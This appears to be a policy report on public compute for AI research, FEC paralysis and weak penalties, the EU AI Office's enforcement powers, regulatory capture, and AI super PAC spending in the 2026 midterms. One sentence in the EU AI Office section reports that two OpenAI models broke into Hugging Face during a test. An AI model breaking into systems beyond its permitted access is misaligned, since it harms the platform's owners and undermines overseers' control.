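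The EU's spending figure, from *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025), covers supercomputers for all kinds of science. The largest is JUPITER in Germany, which opened in September 2025. EuroHPC has chosen 19 "AI Factories", centres that help researchers and companies use its machines for AI. In 2024 it gave four start-ups, including the Latvian translation company Tilde, two million chip-hours each to train language models. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, which are faster than the chips those start-ups used. The EU also plans up to five much larger sites of about 100,000 chips each, with private companies paying much of the cost.

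### Vouchers and universal shares

Compute vouchers would let users make some of the choices that officials and reviewers now make. India has a similar scheme, in which the government pays up to 40% of the price when approved start-ups and researchers rent chips from private companies.

Vouchers could also let researchers pool their shares. Suppose a government gave 10,000 doctoral students 1,000 H100-hours each. At $2 an hour, this would cost $20 million. If 200 students combined their vouchers, they would have 200,000 hours. With the chips running at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to

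200,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP,

roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A project that no review committee liked could still go ahead if enough researchers supported it. But popular subjects would attract more vouchers than neglected ones, and students might feel pressure to give theirs to their supervisors.

Sam Altman suggested a universal share in 2024. Under his "universal basic compute", everyone would own a slice of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate to research. At today's scale the slices would be tiny. If Britain divided a year of Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips among its 69 million people, each would get

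5,448 × 8,760 / 69,000,000 ≈ 0.7 hours,

or about 40 minutes, worth $1.40. The country would have to pool everyone's share for about 18 months to train one model with 10^26 FLOP. Seattle's experience suggests that few people would take part. Only 9% used vouchers worth $100 to support candidates they could read about in the news, and research projects are much less familiar. A share of a private company's capacity would also leave the company in charge of the model and its rules.

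### Compute as a commons

Garrido-Merchán calls the US programme a "quasi-commons", because the government pools the resources but the users don't set the rules. In the long-lasting commons that Ostrom studied, most people affected by the rules could help change them. Those who took from the resource also contributed to it, and penalties for breaking the rules started small. A shared cluster could work the same way. Its members might elect the allocation committee, give more time to groups that supply data or staff, and cut a rule-breaker's share by a tenth before considering expulsion.

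Garrido-Merchán considers a commons that covers only chips fragile. If a company trains a model on a public cluster and keeps it private, the public has paid for the work without gaining any control. A public programme could prevent this by requiring users to publish their models, or at least to give other members access. The BigScience project published its model, BLOOM, in 2022. More than a thousand researchers took part, and a French public supercomputer supplied 384 chips for about three and a half months.

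Federated learning lets a group train a model together, with each member using its own hardware. Each hospital in a network, for example, trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends a coordinator the changes to the model, but not the records. The coordinator averages the changes from all the hospitals. Someone still has to decide what the model is for and who owns it.

### Could public compute support a rival?

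Public money made up about three-quarters of Mamdani's campaign funds. No AI programme comes close to this. The EU's €7 billion for supercomputing is about $1.1 billion a year, enough to cover eight days of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending. Isambard-AI and JUPITER together have about 29,000 Nvidia chips roughly as fast as the H100, equal to 1.7% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Giving one challenger a fifth of OpenAI's compute budget would cost $10 billion a year, more than nine times what the EU spends on supercomputing for all fields of science combined.

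A government couldn't easily get large developers to accept a limit in exchange for help. The presidential public funding system failed because the leading candidates could raise more than it offered, and the gap between private and public money is far wider in AI. A subsidy that rose with a rival's spending, as in Arizona, would probably face fewer legal objections outside elections, but it could cost tens of billions of dollars.

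One large training run is a more realistic aim. JUPITER's chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, could complete 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 / (24,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 120 days.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. Swiss universities have already shown on a smaller scale that a public body can train and publish a large model. In 2025 they released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on a public supercomputer, although it was well behind the best models of its time.

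A rival needs more than compute for the final training run. Companies also pay for experiments, failed runs, later training and some of the world's most expensive researchers, and then they need compute to serve their customers. Answering OpenAI's prompts in 2025 may have taken more than twice the compute that JUPITER could supply in a year. A public project could avoid serving customers by publishing its model for others to run, which would also suit a government that wanted to spread the technology. But hundreds of other research teams would have to wait while JUPITER trained that one model.

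### Research and independent testing

Independent testing needs far less compute. Suppose testers have a model with half a trillion parameters produce a billion tokens, equivalent to several thousand long books. By the usual formula, this takes

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 10^21 FLOP.

Thirty H100s could do this in about a day at 40% of their peak speed. Models usually run less efficiently when they generate text, but even 300 chips would be about 6% of Isambard-AI.

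The larger obstacle is access to the model. Researchers can run an openly released model on a public cluster and examine its internal workings, but they can test a closed model only through the developer's service or with the developer's permission. Public chips therefore don't make them fully independent of the developer. A government that wanted independent tests of the leading closed models would also need agreements or laws that gave testers access.

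Public compute can also support new ideas. Even small grants may help, since many important training methods took only a few chips to test. Bianchini and colleagues examined millions of scientific papers and estimated that a paper had a 16% chance of introducing a lasting new term if it used both AI and a supercomputer, compared with about 5% if it used neither. The best-equipped researchers may also be the most able, so a supercomputer might not help others as much. Only about 1% of AI papers acknowledged using a supercomputer, which suggests that most academic AI research runs on modest equipment.

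### Who profits from public compute

Critics object that public compute sends public money to the companies whose power it is supposed to reduce. In 2021, before the US programme existed, the AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society warned that it could deepen universities' dependence on large cloud companies. Isambard-AI and JUPITER both run on Nvidia chips. Public campaign money also ends up with private companies, such as television stations, but the stations don't compete with the candidates who buy airtime. Microsoft can sell cloud computing to a public programme and also compete with the developers who use it.

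The sums are now too small to strengthen these companies much. If the EU's whole yearly supercomputing budget went to Nvidia, it would add about half a percent to the company's revenue of more than $200 billion. Donated credits may matter more than their dollar value, because researchers who build their tools around one company's cloud may keep using it when the credits run out. The objection would be stronger if governments spent enough to support a serious rival, since much of that money would go to Nvidia and the cloud companies.

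A government can reduce its dependence on Nvidia and the cloud companies by owning its machines and buying from several suppliers. Britain's Dawn supercomputer uses Intel chips, and EuroHPC's LUMI in Finland uses AMD chips. This approach does little to reduce dependence on TSMC, which makes advanced chips for both Nvidia and AMD.

Public compute can also replace spending that would have happened anyway. If a university planned to spend $1 million on cloud computing, but receives $1 million of free chip time and spends its own money on a new building, its researchers have no more compute than they would have had otherwise. Marciniak argues that governments should judge support for private infrastructure partly by what it adds. Public compute programmes could measure what they add by comparing teams that narrowly won an allocation with teams that narrowly missed one. If the losing teams rented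 as much compute elsewhere and did equally good work, the programme would have saved the winners money without spreading access.

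## Who enforces such rules, and can the regulated firms weaken them?

The Federal Election Commission couldn't punish anyone for breaking campaign finance law during the 2026 midterms, because it had two members and needs four votes to act. The European Union's AI regulator can impose far larger fines and has no such voting rule, but it has few people to test the models it oversees. In both fields, the people and companies a rule would restrict also help shape it. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, though any effect on AI policy will take longer to appear.

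### How the FEC decides

The president appoints the FEC's six commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. According to the FEC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), official actions need four votes, so neither party can act alone. When someone files a complaint, the agency's lawyers recommend whether to find reason to believe a violation occurred. A three-to-three split among the commissioners then has much the same effect as a vote to dismiss, because the FEC doesn't investigate.

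Representative Joseph Morelle, a Democrat, said in Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023) that the FEC's staff had found reason to believe Donald Trump's organisation broke the law in 26 of 56 matters, and that the Republican commissioners voted down all 26. The count doesn't show whose reading of the law was right. A fairer test would compare these votes with the same commissioners' votes on similar staff recommendations about Democrats.

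Estimates of how often the FEC deadlocks depend on what they count. In *Supplemental Responses*, three Republican commissioners (Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor) gave Congress figures for 451 cases that the FEC had discussed in closed meetings since April 2019 and closed by May 2023. In 289 of them (64%), there was at least one vote in which neither side got four votes. The commissioners split on every substantive vote in only 64 cases (14%).

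The three commissioners think that even these figures exaggerate the problem. Commissioners often propose a motion they expect to lose, just to put their view on record. The figures also leave out 168 cases that the FEC settled without a meeting, usually because everyone agreed. Including those cases lowers the two shares to

289 / 619 ≈ 47% and 64 / 619 ≈ 10%.

*Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, a Washington Examiner article defending the FEC, puts ties at less than 5% of substantive votes in a typical year and 20% to 30% in the worst years. Counting votes instead of cases makes deadlock look rarer, because a case with ten votes and one tie adds only one tie in ten votes. Neither method gives more weight to a secret $10 million gift than to a late report. *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, argues that the FEC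 has routinely deadlocked in the major cases that either party considered critical.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC lost its quorum on May 1, 2025, after President Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had served for 23 years, and two Republicans resigned. A third Republican left that October to run for Congress, leaving two Democrats (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The FEC had also lacked a quorum for parts of 2008, 2019 and 2020, but never for this long.

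The FEC's staff went on publishing campaign reports, answering questions and preparing cases. But the FEC could not resolve a case, make a rule, issue an advisory opinion or take part in most lawsuits, according to its chair's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026). In July 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, asked the FEC for help with a problem involving artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce*. With only two commissioners, the FEC couldn't have answered them with a new rule.

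More than 300 cases were waiting by December 2026. Nearly a third were close to the five-year time limit for civil penalties, so about a hundred accused people and committees might escape a penalty without any commissioner voting in their favour. According to the podcast Early Returns, the backlog had been 190 cases earlier in the lapse and 450 during the previous lapse.

*Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Senate Rules Committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote on December 1. The full Senate was due to vote on December 7 and seemed likely to confirm them. Their confirmation would give the FEC four members, two from each party. Every action would then need a unanimous vote, and one resignation would end the quorum again.

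Penalties were small even when the FEC had enough members. FEC's *Enforcement Statistics for Fiscal Years 1977-2026* (2026) lists $5.9 million in the fiscal year 2006, $1.4 million in 2024, $1.65 million in 2025, and nothing in the first three months of fiscal 2026. The year 2006 was the highest on record, so comparing later years with it overstates the decline. But political committees reported raising $28.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, up from $8.8 billion in 2012. Penalties in fiscal 2023 and 2024 came to

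$3.8 million / $28.3 billion ≈ 14 cents for every $1,000 raised.

The real ratio is somewhat higher, because the total counts the same money again when one committee passes it to another. Even so, a well-funded committee could treat a likely fine as an ordinary expense, because the average penalty in full enforcement cases that settled in 2025 was $41,820.

Congress sets the FEC's budget, and the FEC regulates members of Congress when they run for office. The agency received $80.9 million for fiscal 2026, less than the AI industry's largest super PAC network had raised by that spring. It had 250 staff in January 2026, the fewest since 1990. For fiscal 2027, the FEC asked for $87.8 million, and the White House budget office proposed $73.9 million.

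### Why the parties wanted a veto

Bradley Smith, a Republican former chairman of the FEC, calls tie votes "a feature, not a bug". In *FEC shows how (and why) bipartisanship can still work*, Smith (2024) asks whether a Democratic candidate would want commissioners chosen by Trump to decide whether she had broken the law, or whether an anti-abortion group would want Biden's appointees to investigate it. An election regulator controlled by one party could cripple the other party's campaigns with investigations, even if it never proved anything. Smith adds that the commissioners can agree when the law is clear. They had recently cleared a large backlog and unanimously updated the rules on internet advertising.

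His argument is a good reason not to give the president's party a majority, but it doesn't justify every feature of the present design. The House passed a bill in 2019 that would have reduced the FEC to five members, with no more than two from either party, so that an independent could break ties. Republicans objected that any change in the balance would make enforcement more political. Much would depend on how the president chose the fifth member, since a loyal supporter can easily register as an independent.

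The Supreme Court has since weakened the protection that Smith values by holding in *Slaughter* that presidents have broad power to remove members of independent agencies, including those balanced between the parties. A president can now dismiss a commissioner over a vote, or dismiss enough commissioners to stop the FEC from acting. Executive Functions points out that neither party would have agreed to create the FEC on those terms. Under the four-vote rule, a president still needs some bipartisan support to use the commission against opponents, unless the president also controls who fills the other party's seats.

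Private lawsuits can also enforce the law. If the FEC fails to act on a complaint within 120 days, the person who filed it can ask a court to declare the delay unlawful. If the FEC then does not comply with the court's ruling within 30 days, that person can sue the alleged violator directly. CREW's *There's a silver lining to a paralyzed FEC* argues that such suits have worked better than the FEC itself, and that a paralysed commission speeds them up. CREW has a stake in this argument because it brings such suits. Few complainants can afford years of litigation.

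### The bodies that would police AI rules

No regulator is currently responsible for limiting how much compute an American company may hold in the United States. The table compares the FEC with three bodies that enforce related rules on AI.

| Regulator | Who decides | Staff | Main sanctions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEC | Four of six commissioners | 250 | Negotiated penalties and lawsuits | Federal campaign money |
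| EU AI Office | European Commission | 36 in the evaluation unit | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; removal from the market | General-purpose AI models |
| US Commerce Department | Officials who answer to the president | Several hundred in its export bureau | Refused licences, fines, trade bans | Chip exports |
| California attorney general | One elected official | No separate AI figure | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Large developers' safety duties |

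The EU AI Office gained most of its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have models taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). If Anthropic sustained its revenue from the second quarter of 2026 for a full year, its turnover would be $46.4 billion and the largest possible fine about $1.4 billion, over 800 times what the FEC collected from everyone in fiscal 2025.

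Using these powers requires staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office as a whole is larger, but those 36 people must keep up with every frontier developer that sells in Europe. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

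The office has since become more active. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on other companies' models, and whistleblowers. National governments, which enforce other parts of the act, have been slower. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

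The US Commerce Department's export bureau can refuse licences, cut companies off from American technology and impose large fines. In 2023 it fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei. The bureau doesn't need votes from both parties, so it can act faster than the FEC. But it has to police every kind of export, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and has relied on about a dozen officers abroad to check where goods end up. Smugglers' success in moving chips to China suggests this isn't enough. A new president can also quickly change what the department does, as Trump did when he ended its plan to collect quarterly reports on large computing clusters.

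The FEC's design makes it hard for a government to persecute its opponents, while the Commerce Department's design makes it easy for the department to act or to stop acting. An agency that decided how much compute each company could hold could be used to ruin a company that had offended the president or to reward one that had donated to the president's party.

### When incumbents write the rules

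Members of Congress write the campaign finance limits that apply to them and their challengers. A sitting member has a well-known name, a paid staff and regular news coverage, while a challenger may have to buy all the attention she gets. In 1978 the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that spending affected challengers' share of the vote much more than incumbents'. If he was right, a low limit hurts challengers more than incumbents, even when it is the same for both.

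The Supreme Court took this danger seriously in *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006). Vermont had limited contributions over a two-year election cycle to $400 for a candidate for governor and $200 for a state house candidate. The Court struck the limits down, partly because they were so low that challengers might be unable to run effective campaigns.

The British and Brazilian studies found the opposite for spending limits: incumbents did worse when the limits were lower. Britain is the better test because Members of Parliament set the limits for their own seats, while the Brazilian study concerns mayors, whom national legislators had less reason to protect than themselves. British incumbents still lost votes when the limits were lowered. So politicians don't always write limits that favour themselves, or don't always know which limits would. They can also protect themselves without changing the limits,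 by underfunding the regulator or leaving seats on it empty.

Economists use the term "capture" for a similar problem in business regulation, where an industry gains control over its regulator or the rules. Large companies can benefit from a rule even without weakening it, because they can afford to comply more easily than smaller competitors. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 rate, but 5% for a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million.

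Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have favored the largest technology suppliers for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

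Large AI developers have tried to shape the rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Time reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to make the AI Act less strict. Developers also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and campaign groups complained that the largest companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else.

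But Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and OpenAI's president is one of the biggest donors to a network that wants light regulation. If strict rules mainly protected the leading companies, these companies ought to welcome them. SB 53 also puts most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, so the start-up in the example would avoid those duties. Anthropic's support for such laws is harder to interpret. It could gain from rules that burden its competitors more, but it has proposed a lower compute threshold that it expects to affect itself more than most competitors.

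The text of a rule is better evidence of capture than the list of its supporters. An exemption for small companies makes capture less likely, while a compute allowance based on past use would favour the largest companies no matter who proposed it.

### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's two main super PAC networks disagree about regulation. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation under a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million. Together with their firm, they had contributed $100 million by the spring, so the firm would have given about half.

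Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave to the related nonprofit, which may use the money for policy education but not for elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records. Stan later reported more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, roughly $23 million in total. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

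After the primary, both networks became more cautious. By late October they had spent only 5% of their money on general election races that either party might win. Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

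News reports give very different totals for the industry's political spending because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| "Hundreds of millions" | A broad estimate from July 2026 for the whole sector |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats during the cycle |
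| $59.2 million | The two networks' spending to late October: $50.7 million in primaries and $8.5 million in the general election |

The last row adds figures from The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Some of the $20 million gap between that row and the $79 million is late spending. Leading the Future alone spent about $10 million on the general election, more than both networks together had spent on it by the end of October. Much of the rest probably came from other groups, such as Innovation Council Action, a newer super PAC with aims similar to Leading the Future's.

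Gift totals are larger than spending totals because not all of the money went to congressional races. Groups also pay staff and work on state campaigns, and Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

### Did the money buy anything?

The results don't show that AI money is harmless, or that it backfired. Democrats won control of the Senate in a good year for the party, so many Republicans in close races would probably have lost whether or not AI companies supported them. To measure the money's effect, a researcher would have to compare the Republicans the networks supported with similar Republicans they didn't support.

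Win rates are just as misleading when a network backs safe candidates. Suppose it supports 50 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and five who have an even chance. It can expect to win

50 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.5 = 50 of 55 races,

or 91%, even if its money changes nothing. Sledge suggests that the purpose of backing safe candidates may be to make a few friends in Congress, since a handful of members can sometimes stop a bill.

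The Bores race is just as hard to interpret. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate lost. Leading the Future kept one author of an AI law out of Congress, but the seat went to another supporter of AI safety. Its spending may have more effect on state legislators who are thinking of sponsoring AI bills, because they now know that a super PAC might spend $8 million against them. If some decide not to sponsor a bill for that reason, election results won't show it.

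The networks want to influence laws, but the Congress elected in November 2026 can't vote on any until it meets in January 2027. Later research could compare how members the networks helped and similar members they didn't help vote on overriding state AI laws. Even a clear difference might only show that the networks had chosen people who already agreed with them. Research could also check whether fewer state legislators introduced AI bills after the Bores race.

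The crypto industry's election spending gives some idea of what the AI companies hoped for. Its super PAC Fairshake, whose methods Leading the Future copied, and two sister groups spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. About $40 million of that went towards defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted strict rules for crypto. Brown lost by less than four points, so the money could have decided the race, but Trump won Ohio by eleven points, and the national swing to Republicans could have been enough to defeat Brown on its own.

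In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act with votes from both parties. The law covers digital currencies tied to the dollar, and much of the crypto industry wanted it. Politicians may have feared that the industry would spend against them as it had against Sherrod Brown. But Trump had also promised to support crypto, and his party had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The timing is consistent with the industry's money having bought the policy, but doesn't prove that it did.

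Most voters also had no strong views about crypto, so politicians could do the industry a favour with little political risk. AI companies lacked this advantage in 2026. By the midterms, data centres and fears about jobs had made AI a leading issue, and opponents could attack a candidate over a donation from an AI super PAC. If this explains the difference, the AI industry's money should be most effective on technical questions that voters don't follow, such as how a regulator counts training compute.

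### Does campaign finance reform have to come first?

Courts have allowed super PACs to spend without limit since 2010, yet California still enacted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act. These laws require companies to publish and report information, which costs large developers little. A cap on compute could cost them billions of dollars, so they would presumably fight it much harder. Reporting rules can therefore pass without campaign finance reform, but a strict cap might require it first.

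Full reform could take a very long time. A limit on independent spending would require either the Supreme Court to reverse its position or a constitutional amendment ratified by 38 states. Meanwhile, a developer that quadrupled its compute every year would have sixteen times as much after two years. Even full reform might not be enough, because companies would still have lobbyists, lawyers and technical knowledge that officials need.

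Some improvements to campaign finance law would help without raising the same constitutional problem. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, Issue One, a group that wants stricter rules, asks Congress to make political advertisers name their donors before election day. A working FEC could also rule on whether Leading the Future's payments to two new Delaware companies hid which firms did the work. Voters would then know more about who was paying to influence AI law while legislators were writing it.

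Companies can also keep trying to weaken an AI law after it passes, by lobbying for a smaller enforcement budget or a federal law that overrides it. The FEC's long paralysis suggests that duties that don't depend on a commission vote would hold up best. Its investigations stopped for lack of four votes, but candidates kept filing reports and staff kept publishing them, because the law sets the deadlines and no commissioner has to approve each release. A law on compute could likewise set reporting dates and require automatic publication. It could also let outsiders sue a company that failed to file.
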